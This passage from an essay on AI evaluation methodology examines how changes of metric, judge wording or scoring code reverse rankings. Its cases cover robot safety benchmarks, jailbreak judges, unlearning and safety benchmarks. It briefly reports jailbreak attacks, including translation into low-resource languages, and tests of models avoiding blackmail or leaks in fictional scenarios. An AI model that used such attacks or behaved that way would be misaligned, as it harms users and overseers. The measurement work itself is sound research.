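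Reversals this clear were uncommon. After Jiang excluded a policy that didn't work properly, only two of 24 pairs of results in an earlier exploratory comparison met the study's criteria for a reversal. The second, between SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, disappeared when Jiang capped each episode's cost. The evidence also comes from only five tasks. If they are meant to represent a wider set, neither the released nor the revised gap between π₀ and SmolVLA is statistically significant (*t* = 1.49 and −2.13, where significance requires |*t*| of at least 2.78).

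### Which evaluator produced a published score

The scoring for StatePreservation, a task group in which the robot has to move a container without spilling its contents, has an even simpler fault. At L1, one of the released evaluator's checks always reported a violation and added to the cost once, on success, so the cost is exactly ten times the success rate. All six models in the paper by Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. SmolVLA has the lowest cost, 1.8, because it succeeded 18% of the time, while OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA have the highest, 7.6, with a success rate of 76%.

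On this set of tasks, the trade-off between success and safety that Zhang and colleagues inferred from their results comes entirely from the scoring code. A real trade-off may exist elsewhere in the benchmark, but the published costs are poor evidence for it wherever the evaluator added cost for success.

Jiang used the same pattern to work out which leaderboard entries the released evaluator could have scored, and 26 of 30 fit. An estimate of the false charges suggests that removing them would swap 93 pairs of entries on DynamicObstacles L0, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.56 with the published order. The count of 93 depends on assumptions about which tasks each policy completed, and only six pairs would swap under every assumption. The faulty code was still in the version that users install by default and in 14 of 18 public copies of the project.

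If each entry recorded its evaluator, readers would not have to work out which one produced the score. Jiang proposes a "version card" giving the exact version of the evaluator and simulator, the random seeds, and how episodes start. Readers could use the card to identify scores that aren't comparable, but they would also need the episodes to correct them. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes publishing the record of each episode with the scoring rule, so that others can apply a different rule to the same behaviour. Running the motionless robot after every change to the evaluator would also be easy, because it needs no trained policy or graphics processor.

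### Why the revised evaluator isn't a validated measure

Jiang doesn't treat either order as a safety ranking, even though the revised one favors π₀. Under the revised evaluator, the two policies score almost the same when they succeed, and the whole gap comes from failures. Penalties for falls at the end of failed episodes account for 19.3% of the gap (2.75 of 14.22), and most of the rest comes from contact between the gripper and obstacles.

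Failed episodes run for the full 300 steps, while successful ones take about 100, so a failing policy has about three times as long to accumulate cost from contact. SmolVLA's failures also have a much higher cost per step than its successes, so length is only part of the explanation. If SmolVLA had succeeded as often as π₀, with its average cost per success and per failure unchanged, its overall cost would have been about 2.8 instead of 15.3. It would still have ranked below π₀, but by less than 2 points.

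Much of the contact is real. In 79% of the SmolVLA episodes that only the revised evaluator penalized for contact, an obstacle moved more than 2 cm or tilted at least 30°, compared with 6% in a control comparison. A policy that knocks things over should receive some penalty even if it also fails the task.

The revised definition of a fall uses only an object's tilt, so the incorrect starting poses still in the code don't affect it. However, it would presumably miss an object that drops off a shelf and lands upright. The test with the motionless robot can't reveal missed falls, because it only checks for false alarms.

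Jiang had planned to check the evaluator's verdicts against human judgments but used two copies of a language model instead. Where the released and revised evaluators differed, the copies' judgments matched the revised one more often. The main test, which checked whether the evaluator labels too many safe moments unsafe, was inconclusive.

### When a link with capability is a defect

Before this leaderboard existed, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) had raised the concern that safety scores can track ability. The paper combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. It then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on safety benchmarks, oriented so that higher meant safer. About half of the safety benchmarks studied correlated strongly with capability.

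| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

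Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise, and advertise the result as progress on safety. They called this "safetywashing".

The choice of metric could create the link. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration on the same general-knowledge test. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score splits into two parts:

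$$\text{Brier}=\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

Only the first of the two terms that add up to the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always gives 80% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second is underconfident but has a better score of 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, since lower scores are better. The Brier score works for comparing calibration methods on one model, but when it is used to rank different models, the ranking mostly reflects their accuracy.

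But a correlation with capability isn't always a fault. A robot with better control of its arm will probably hit fewer obstacles, and a good measure of collisions should reflect that. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems may cause fewer accidents, and they advise researchers to prioritise problems that better models won't solve anyway. That is reasonable advice about where to put effort, but it doesn't mean the metric ranks policies wrongly, since someone buying a robot wants the one that breaks fewer things, even if the only reason is that it is more capable.

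The size of the effect also matters. In a discussion of *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a forum post about the paper, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that a benchmark's scores can correlate strongly with capability but barely vary between models. In that case, targeted safety work could still raise scores far more than a larger model would.

Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 and found a correlation of −0.44 between a knowledge score and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. With the sample expanded to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not validate a benchmark, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

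The link between the score and success is a defect when the score changes with success even if the dangerous behaviour stays the same. The false falls are a clear case. The motionless robot could expose them because it had no behaviour to penalise, whereas a correlation alone could also have come from a real trade-off between speed and care.

A system can also look safe because it is incapable, even when the scoring code works as intended. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, scores how much of each task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, although it was one of the weakest on a test of scientific knowledge. The score doesn't separate its refusals from its failed attempts.

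### Scoring successes and failures separately

Reporting cost separately for successful and failed episodes, as Jiang recommends, would have revealed the leaderboard's problem much earlier. Successful episodes had a cost of about 7 to 10 each, and failed episodes had almost none. Behaviour can't easily explain that difference, because failed episodes last three times as long.

Another useful figure is the share of episodes in which the robot completes its task without a violation. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) reports it alongside cumulative cost, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports it alongside the collision rate. A robot that never moves has a perfect cost but scores zero on this measure. The share can't replace cost, though, because it treats a policy that stops harmlessly the same as one that smashes a glass.

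Separating the outcomes can introduce a different bias, because policies succeed on different tasks. Under the released evaluator, SmolVLA had a higher cost per success than π₀, but nearly all of the difference came from wrongly recorded costs rather than behaviour. Almost all of these errors on this level were on teapots, and the two teapot tasks made up about 57% of SmolVLA's successes, compared with 39% of π₀'s. Comparing the policies on each task separately would avoid this bias.

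Rankings of robot policies also depend on the code that decides what counts as a success. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found 22 bugs in seven robot benchmarks and showed that fixing such problems can reverse rankings. In one task, a robot that was supposed to put a bottle in a bin knocked it off the table, and the benchmark recorded a success because the bottle rolled into the target area.

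## What moved the rankings in the eight cases

In all eight cases, changing the metric changed the order of the methods, but for different reasons. The table gives one main comparison from each case.

| Ranked items | Change to the metric | How far the order moved | Known truth available | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six heatmap methods | IoU to pointing game | Tau −0.20, or 0.60 after averaging ranks within datasets | No, human marks show only where the object is | Different constructs |
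| More than 15 heatmap methods | Replacement value in the deletion score | Large changes here, but tau of at least 0.91 in a later study | No | Setting |
| Eight jailbreak attacks | Keyword matching to a StrongREJECT-style judge | Tau-b −0.47, with one attack going from first to last | No, but researchers read 50 responses | Different procedures |
| Six chat models | Wording of the judge's instructions | Mean tau 0.89 | No | Setting |
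| Eight unlearning methods | Forgetting to privacy | Tau-b −0.57, with one method going from first to last | Yes, a model trained without the data | Different constructs |
| Four close variants of a sparse autoencoder | One quality score to another | Mean rho 0.08 | Only on artificial data | Mostly noise |
| Twelve reasoning models | Panel of models to a stricter judge | Tau 0.55, with one model going from first to seventh | No | Different constructs under one name |
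| Two robot policies | Released to revised scoring code | The two swapped places | Partly, from a robot that never moves | Coupling with task success |

The coefficients are only roughly comparable because the cases rank different numbers of items. They also overstate how common reversals are, since researchers are more likely to write a paper about a ranking that changed than about one that didn't.

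### Causes and remedies

Two conflicting rankings can both be correct when their metrics measure different things, as with the pointing game and IoU, or forgetting and privacy.

Researchers can resolve the disagreement between the two scores by deciding which construct matters for the task and ranking the methods on that. Testing more images would only make the disagreement more certain. Averaging the two scores hides the disagreement and makes the top-ranked method depend on how they are averaged.

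If two procedures are meant to measure the same thing but score an item differently, at least one of them is wrong about that item. Researchers use both keyword matching and StrongREJECT-style judges to measure attack success, and a garbled translation of the request can't be both a success and a failure. Researchers can resolve such disagreements by comparing each procedure with human labels, separately for each attack.

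Two procedures with similar averages can still disagree on many individual traces, so finding such a pair doesn't solve the problem. Young found that two classifiers gave almost the same rate of faithful reasoning for hints about how a grader would mark the question, but disagreed on 543 of the 2,829 traces (19%). One classifier accepted 313 of these and the other accepted the remaining 230, so the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the averages.

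For some settings, such as the rule for ties in the pointing game, one choice is clearly fairer than the others. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that a common implementation counts a hit if any of the pixels sharing the heatmap's highest value lies inside the object. Methods that score whole regions at once, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, can have hundreds or thousands of such pixels, which gives them many more chances at a hit than a pixel-by-pixel method, which usually has one. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP.

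Other settings have no correct value, such as which of two synonyms to use in a judge's instructions. For these, researchers can only try several values and rely on the parts of the ranking that stay the same. They shouldn't simply choose the value that gives the most stable ranking.

Coupling occurs when a score moves with something it isn't meant to measure. The released robot code added cost for completing the task, and deletion scores fall when a classifier is less confident. The remedy is to remove the faulty term or to compare only items that match on the unintended factor, such as episodes that all succeeded. Summarising the scores differently may not help. Jiang tried three summaries, including the share of episodes with any violation and the cost per step, and under each one the policies still ranked in opposite orders in the two versions of the code. Recording more episodes would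 have narrowed the error bars without correcting the order.

Noise requires repetition, but of the step that produces it, which for the close variants of a sparse autoencoder was often training.

### Whether clear differences survive

The results in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* fit well with the expectation that a large lead survives a change of metric and a small one disappears. The table groups its 15 pairs of models by the difference in their harmful rates, averaged over the 12 wordings. The last column gives the share of random resamples in which at least two wordings disagreed about which model was safer.

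| Difference in average harmful rate | Pairs | Resamples with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 points | 3 | 52% to 84% |
| 5 to 10 points | 4 | 11% to 56% |
| Over 10 points | 8 | 1% or less |

The biggest exception is the jailbreak that translates requests into low-resource languages. It scored 82 points above the last-placed attack under keyword matching, but 13 points below that same attack under the StrongREJECT-style judge. The unlearning method GradDiff is another exception. It led the forgetting ranking by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 but came last on privacy.

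Stricter wordings raised DeepSeek V3's harmful rate much more than GPT-4.1's, but DeepSeek V3 already had the higher rate, so this widened an existing gap. Moving from keyword matching to the other judge removed nearly all of translation's successes and raised the score of one other attack. A large lead therefore protects a ranking well against a change that affects all the items similarly, but not when the lead comes from a quirk of one item that only one of the metrics picks up.

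### Whether metrics agree more when the items differ greatly

The metrics Chanin tested agreed much more on very different sparse autoencoders than on close variants. This makes sense because noise matters less when the true differences are large.

The eight jailbreaks don't fit this pattern. They differ enormously in technique and score, yet two judges ranked them in largely opposite orders. In the same experiment, by Nguyen and colleagues, all three judges ranked the three target models in the same order when results were averaged over the attacks, with Vicuna the most vulnerable and Llama 2 the least. Vicuna's rate was 87% to Llama 2's 45% under keyword matching, and 47% to 10% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. This agreement could be luck (the chance is one in 36 if the judges' orders are unrelated), but a plausible reason is that the models differ in how readily they comply, which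 affects all the judges' scores. The attacks also differ in how they change the response, and the judges score those changes differently. Metrics tend to agree when the items differ in a quality that both metrics capture, and other differences can reduce agreement.

This also means that a high coefficient is easy to get by adding weak methods. Suppose two metrics rank four good methods in exactly opposite orders, so that tau is −1. Now add six poor methods that both metrics place below the good ones, in the same order. Of the 45 pairs, 39 now agree and six disagree, so

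$$\tau=\frac{39-6}{45}=0.73$$

The metrics still disagree about every pair of methods that anyone would consider using.

### Checks that tell the causes apart

Researchers who find a reversal can narrow down its cause in five steps:

1. Run the same metric again without changing anything. If the order changes, noise may be the whole explanation.
2. Score the same saved outputs with both metrics. If the reversal remains, it comes from the scoring and not from a change in behaviour.
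3. Change one setting at a time to find which of them produces the reversal.
4. Score items of known quality. If a metric gets their order wrong, it isn't measuring that quality.
5. Read the items on which the metrics disagree, to see whether the definitions differ or one of the metrics is making mistakes.

Saved outputs matter in the second step because rerunning a system with the same random seed may not reproduce its behaviour. Jiang ran each robot policy with the same seeds under both versions of the code. Actions matched in every analysed episode on the easier level, but in only 121 of SmolVLA's 600 episodes on the next level. Saved outputs aren't enough for jailbreaks that use a judge to decide when to stop.

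*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 heatmap methods on eight image classifiers. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had the best scores on most of the classifiers in the pointing game, which checks whether a heatmap's peak falls inside a target, when the target was a box around the object. A second test suggested that this was largely because boxes are so easy to hit. But that test replaced the boxes with exact outlines and also measured the share of the heatmap's total intensity inside the object instead of the position of its peak, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came from the boxes alone.

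When two changes interact, the effect of each can depend on which is made first. A Shapley decomposition addresses this by averaging each change's effect over both orders. Jiang used this method on the two robot policies and attributed about 77% of the 16.7-point shift in their cost gap to new definitions of a violation, and the rest to new rules about when a violation adds to the cost.

For the fourth step, researchers can often make items of known quality by damaging good ones. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate answers from 1 to 10, then rate altered versions of them. Some had added reasoning errors, which ought to lower the rating. Others kept the information but had a fearful tone, which should barely affect it.

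| Average change in rating | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors added | −1.12 | −2.00 | −4.53 |
| Fearful tone | −0.44 | −0.86 | −1.95 |

Ranking the three models by how much they penalised errors puts Qwen3 first. But all three took off about 40% as much for a fearful tone as for faulty reasoning, so Qwen3 was harsher without being more discerning. The ratings were of general quality, so they don't show how well the models would judge harmfulness.

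A similar test for heatmaps is to randomise part of the classifier. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, found that heatmaps built only from the classifier's internal activations hardly changed when its final stage was randomised. Such heatmaps can't explain why the classifier chose one class over another, however well they match the marked object.

Even when the true answer is known, researchers may still have to choose which kind of quality to measure. Chanin measured the true quality of artificial sparse autoencoders by whether they found the right directions and by whether their latents were active at the right times. With 500 latents, the TPP score had a correlation of 0.60 with the first measure and −0.49 with the second, so at this setting it was a fair guide to the first but misleading about the second.

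It helps to count the disputed items in each direction before reading them. For hints that gave someone's opinion, nearly all the disagreements between Young's two classifiers went the same way, which suggests that one classifier applies a stricter definition. For hints about grading, the disagreements split 313 to 230. Strictness alone can't explain that split, so mistakes are more likely there. Reading the items also takes little work. Nguyen and colleagues needed to read only 50 responses to find out why translation had scored so well.

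### Whether a reversal discredits a benchmark

Some researchers treat reversals as a reason to distrust or abandon a metric. If an arbitrary setting can reverse a ranking, whoever chooses the setting can choose which method ranks higher. Picard and colleagues warn that someone could pick a replacement value to favour a particular heatmap method, and Chanin advises against using TPP and the related score SCR. The cases that best support this view are keyword matching for jailbreaks, SCR with 500 latents, and the released robot code. In all three, researchers had evidence beyond the reversal itself, because they had read the supposed successes, compared the scores with known features, or recorded falls for objects that the robot had never touched.

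Others argue that metrics should disagree when they measure different things. Young describes faithfulness as "a family of related constructs" and considers both the lenient and the strict reading of a trace defensible. The unlearning results from Dorna and colleagues support this view well, because a privacy score that always matched the forgetting score would not have revealed which methods forget too aggressively. The pointing game and IoU are another example, since they suit different uses of a heatmap.

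The weakness of this second position is that people can use it to excuse any metric after the fact. Its defenders should be able to say in advance what the metric measures and which items it will rank differently. They can do this for forgetting and privacy, because a method that destroys too much should do well on forgetting and badly on privacy. It is much harder to think of a purpose for which a sparse autoencoder should rank well when a test uses one latent and badly when it uses ten.

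The first position goes too far if it treats every reversal as proof of a fault. It can also make agreement between metrics look more reassuring than it is. Keyword matching and the trained classifier mostly agreed on the ranking of the eight jailbreaks, and both put translation first.

Harm benchmarks don't fit neatly into either position. The judge can be wrong about a copyright request only after the benchmark's designers have decided what counts as harmful.

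## How a benchmark should report the robustness of its ranking

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains its scoring in more detail than most safety papers do, but it doesn't report whether its results would hold under a different metric. MLCommons is an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first as plain text and then wrapped in jailbreaks, and had a group of language models judge the responses.

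Each model gets a grade that depends on how it compares with a reference model. If *S* is the share of a model's responses that break the rules, and *S*_ref is the same share for the reference model, then

$$S^*=\frac{S}{S_{\text{ref}}}$$

A model is Very Good if *S*\* is at most 0.5, Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair if it is at least 1.5 but below 3, and Poor if it is 3 or more. The top grade, Excellent, requires *S* to be at most 0.1%, regardless of how the reference model performs. The benchmark also reports a "resilience gap", the amount *S* rises when the requests are wrapped in jailbreaks.

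MLCommons publishes the scoring rubric, the stages of judging and the judge's overall error rates. It withholds the attack prompts and the judge's models, instructions and thresholds so that developers can't tune their models to them. Authorised auditors can still see the full records.

The paper includes one robustness check, for an attack that used one of the graded models and may have put that model at a disadvantage. If the model's share is *R* over all 11 attacks and *r* under this one, its share without this attack is (11*R* − *r*)/10. Since *r* can't exceed 1, removing the attack can lower the share by at most (1 − *R*)/10, which would not change the grade, according to the paper. This is a good way to report robustness, but it covers only one attack and one model, and the paper has no such check for the judge or the reference model.

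The benchmark should also report judge error rates that apply to its own responses. On a human-labelled sample, the judge missed 16.4% of the responses that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. At those rates, it would flag 37.9% of responses even if every model were perfectly safe. The benchmark's overall figures are only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% under jailbreaks, so those error rates can't apply to its own responses. The labelled sample may have contained harder cases. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published scores.

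Maple and colleagues expect relative grading to cancel part of the error common to all models. However, division only cancels an error that multiplies every share by the same factor. Suppose two models really break the rules in 5% and 20% of responses, and the judge catches 80% of violations but also flags 10% of safe responses. The measured shares are 13.5% and 24%. If the first model is the reference, the second should have an *S*\* of 4 and a Poor grade, but it gets 1.8 and a Fair grade.

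Changing the reference model can change the models' grades but not their order. A model with a share of 30% is graded Fair if the reference has 15% and Good if the reference has 25%. The reference is the second-best of the smaller models on plain requests, and only three smaller models completed the test. Two of the ten models originally selected were dropped when a hosting service changed what it offered, and losing them could have changed which model was the reference.

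Ranking by the resilience gap can also give a very different order from ranking by the share of violations under attack. For the 11 categories of harm, the two rankings have a Kendall's tau of −0.09. Violent crime has the largest gap, at 15.1 points, but the third-lowest share of violations under attack.

MLCommons could test the effect of its choice of judge without revealing how the judge works. It tried several candidate judges before choosing one, and it saved the responses. It could regrade those responses with the runners-up and publish how many grades change.

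### Running every defensible analysis

Psychologists developed a general method for this kind of check, called multiverse analysis. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every sensible combination and report all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated the method on a published claim that fertility affects women's religious and political views, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original researchers had to decide, for example, which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile and whether to class women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single.

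Steegen et al. identified five such choices. For the study's first sample, the options gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, or 120 after removing inconsistent ones. The original paper reported an effect on religiosity with a *p*-value of 0.012, but only seven of the 120 combinations gave a value below 0.05. In the second sample, 88 of 210 combinations did.

The full set of results also showed which choices mattered. In the second sample, much of the disagreement came from how to classify the women who had picked the ambiguous answer about dating. A clearer question would have removed that choice. Steegen et al. call this "deflating" the multiverse. Harm benchmarks could remove a similar choice by telling the judge whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text counts as harmful.

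A benchmark can display the results as a specification curve, which plots the results of different analyses from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) includes only analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant. The table below uses this approach for two of the six models that *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* scored with 12 wordings of a judge's instructions. Each row gives GLM-5's harmful rate minus that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, in percentage points.

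| GLM-5 minus Sonnet | Judging | Persona | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.8 | Overall verdict | Yes | 1 |
| −0.2 | Overall verdict | Yes | 2 |
| 0.0 | Overall verdict | No | 1 |
| 0.2 | Overall verdict | Yes | 3 |
| 0.9 | Overall verdict | No | 2 |
| 1.2 | Overall verdict | No | 3 |
| 2.1 | Claim by claim | Yes | 1 |
| 2.4 | Claim by claim | Yes | 3 |
| 3.5 | Claim by claim | Yes | 2 |
| 3.6 | Claim by claim | No | 2 |
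| 3.7 | Claim by claim | No | 1 |
| 7.2 | Claim by claim | No | 3 |

The table splits cleanly into two groups by type of judging, and the three versions are spread across both. Someone who looked only at the average harmful rates would have attributed the unstable order of these two models to the version.

### Which choices belong in the analysis

*Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), calls an analysis defensible if a researcher could justify it to a reviewer as the only analysis in the paper. The justification might come from theory, convention or evidence. Each combination of options has to pass this test as a whole. For example, a judge that is accurate enough for single jailbreak attempts may not be accurate enough for the best of 50 attempts.

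Two defensible analyses may still answer different questions. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, therefore sort alternatives into those that are equivalent, those that are not, and those whose equivalence is uncertain. This gives a fairly simple way to sort the metrics that safety researchers use:

- Two judge instructions that differ only in synonyms are equivalent, so both belong in the analysis.
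- The pointing game and IoU are not equivalent, and nor are forgetting and privacy scores. Putting either pair in one multiverse would make a difference between two questions look like a fragile answer to one.
- Keyword matching isn't a defensible measure of how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, given how badly it matched the human ranking of attacks.
- Claim-by-claim and overall judging are an uncertain case. Under claim-by-claim judging, one dangerous claim makes the whole response harmful, which might penalise long answers more. A benchmark could include both but show the results separately.

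Nettle similarly argues in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy* that the set should contain only reasonable tests of the same research question.

### A worked report on six models

The 12 wordings can be summarised by checking, for each pair of models, whether any wording reverses the order given by the others. DeepSeek V3 ranks as the most harmful model under all 12, and GLM-5 always ranks as more harmful than Kimi K2.5. Sonnet's position varies. It is safer than GLM-5 under nine wordings, less safe under two and tied under one, and it is less safe than Kimi under 11 and safer under one.

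Thirteen of the 15 pairs have no contradiction, although two of these include a tie. The 13 pairs form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. In the diagram, a model to the left of ≺ is never rated more harmful than one to its right.

$$\text{MiniMax M2}\prec\text{GPT-4.1}\prec\left\{\begin{array}{c}\text{Kimi K2.5}\prec\text{GLM-5}\\[4pt]\text{Claude Sonnet 4.6}\end{array}\right\}\prec\text{DeepSeek V3}$$

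A league table based on the average rates would put Sonnet fourth, between Kimi and GLM-5, but the partial order also allows Sonnet to be third or fifth. The league table would not show that Sonnet's place is much less certain than DeepSeek's.

Rank ranges are more compact. The fourth column below gives each model's best and worst rank across the wordings, where 1 is the safest. A tied model can take any of the tied places. The last column also allows for chance in the choice of requests. There, a pair of models counts as settled only if its order differed between wordings in at most 1% of random resamples. A model's best possible rank is then one plus the number of models settled as safer, and its worst is six minus the number settled as less safe.

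| Model | Average harmful rate | Range of rates | Ranks across wordings | Ranks allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 1.6% | 0.0–4.2% | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.5% | 3.2–5.2% | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.5% | 3.9–17.7% | 2–4 | 1–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.1% | 4.8–21.9% | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| GLM-5 | 16.0% | 7.9–26.6% | 4–5 | 3–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.2% | 13.3–37.5% | 6 | 6 |

Ranges can make an order look less certain than it is. Kimi and GLM-5 could both rank fourth, and the ranges of their harmful rates overlap widely, but GLM-5 has the higher rate under every wording. The ranges overlap because a strict wording raises both models' rates. Readers can see this consistent order only if the benchmark compares the models within each wording, as the partial order does.

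Once we allow for chance, only eight of the 15 pairs of models have a settled order, and three models could plausibly be the safest. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) notes that confidence intervals are common for scores, and argues that benchmarks also need them for ranks.

The pairwise reversal rate is a third format, but it needs a careful definition. Zhang's version counts any disagreement among the wordings, so adding wordings can raise the rate but not lower it. If each of 12 wordings independently had a 5% chance of reversing a pair in a resample, at least one would do so 46% of the time. Wordings applied to the same responses aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a reversal rate from 12 wordings is still hard to compare with one from three. A clearer report would give the number of wordings that rank each method higher, such as 9 to 2 with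 one tie, and the share of resamples in which each wording's ranking of the pair reverses.

Short and colleagues stress that the counts are not probabilities. GLM-5 came out less safe than Sonnet under nine of the 12 wordings, but that doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that it is less safe. All six claim-by-claim wordings were among the nine, so a set with more overall-verdict wordings would probably have split more evenly.

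Some benchmarks already publish parts of such a report. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models on a summarisation task with three versions of the prompt and reported each model's largest change of rank. The average tau was 0.683, so about one pair in six changed order between two versions, but the best and worst groups of models remained separate. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which ranks five systems for flagging harmful content, repeated its rankings with fewer test items and with each source of items left out in turn. With 50 items per source instead of 200, the ranking by accuracy (measured by F1, which balances missed harms against false alarms) was unchanged in 92% of random draws. The ranking by calibration was less stable, and its average rho with the full result was 0.87. These checks change the items rather than the scoring, so they complement a multiverse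 of judge wordings but can't replace it.

### Why combining metrics doesn't remove the choice

It is tempting to avoid the problem by combining all the metrics into one ranking. Suppose three metrics rank three methods as follows.

| Metric | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three metrics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote produces a cycle with no overall winner. Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie. Leaving out one metric breaks the tie, but the winner depends on which metric is left out. C has the best average rank without metric 1, A without metric 2, and B without metric 3. *The Benchmark Lottery* warned that the choice of tasks can favour some models, and the choice of metrics can too.

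Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem implies that no rule for combining metrics' rankings of three or more methods can always produce a complete and consistent ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if every metric puts method A above method B, the combined ranking must too. Second, the combined order of A and B must depend only on how the metrics order those two. Third, no single metric may always determine the combined ranking by itself.

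Averaging ranks violates the second condition. Suppose A beats B on two metrics and loses to B on a third. Their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A wins. Now add two weak methods that rank below both A and B on the first two metrics but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B now wins even though neither method's scores have changed.

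Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They found that the more the order of models varies across a benchmark's tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to irrelevant changes. A benchmark that covers many aspects of safety is therefore likely to have a less stable overall ranking than a narrow benchmark.

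Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids the problem with weak methods but requires choosing a scale. A metric with widely spread scores counts for more than one whose scores are close together. This is how two of the eight datasets put Integrated Gradients second among the heatmap methods by average IoU. The partial order of the six models meets all of Arrow's conditions, but only because it does not rank every pair of models.

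A combined score can still be useful if its weights reflect what a particular user needs. The benchmark should also publish the separate scores and show how the result changes with other reasonable weights. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) does something similar for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. It varies the datasets and the way it combines scores, and marks the models that hold their position across nine tasks.

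### A minimum report

The recommendations from the different cases fit into eight items. The last column fills them in for the six-model comparison.

| Item | What to report | Six models, 12 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and construct | What the ranking is supposed to show | Which model least often gives specific, actionable help with HarmBench's 400 requests |
| Scoring configuration | Judge, full instructions, rubric, thresholds, and rule for combining results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, with 12 published instructions; 4.6% of verdicts unreadable and excluded |
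| Budgets | Number of attempts and other resources, matched across methods | One response per request for every model |
| Judge errors | False positives and false negatives for each method or model | Not measured |
| Saved outputs | Every prompt, response and verdict, for rescoring | Judge instructions and analysis code listed for release, but not responses |
| Evaluator version | Exact version of the scoring code and any simulator | Judge model named and analysis code released |
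| Validation | Evidence that the score tracks a known truth | None, since there were no human labels |
| Surviving conclusions | Which orders hold, and under which choices | DeepSeek V3 is the least safe; MiniMax M2 is safer than Sonnet and GLM-5; GPT-4.1 is safer than GLM-5 |

The second item takes the most space. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would also include the judge's inference settings, any policy text or examples it sees, and evidence of its calibration. They suggest listing all the scoring procedures the researchers considered, with the reasons for choosing the one they used. This would help readers spot a metric chosen because it gave a convenient result.

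Saved outputs are probably the most valuable item because other people can use them to fill in several other items. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define success ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. Without detailed records, these problems often can't be corrected later, and the team had to run new experiments for its own case study. If a benchmark can't publish harmful responses, it can give auditors access to them, as MLCommons does. For robots, Jiang's proposed version card would cover much of the sixth item.

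Measuring the judge's errors takes the most human work, but a benchmark can start with the pairs of models whose order the wordings leave unsettled, such as Sonnet and GLM-5.

Which conclusions survive depends on which choices the researchers varied. The conclusions in the table all come from one judge model. The rankings agreed less when the judge model changed too, so some of these conclusions might not survive if several judges each used all 12 wordings. A benchmark should say that its ranking holds "under these 12 wordings and this judge" instead of simply calling it robust.

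### Objections

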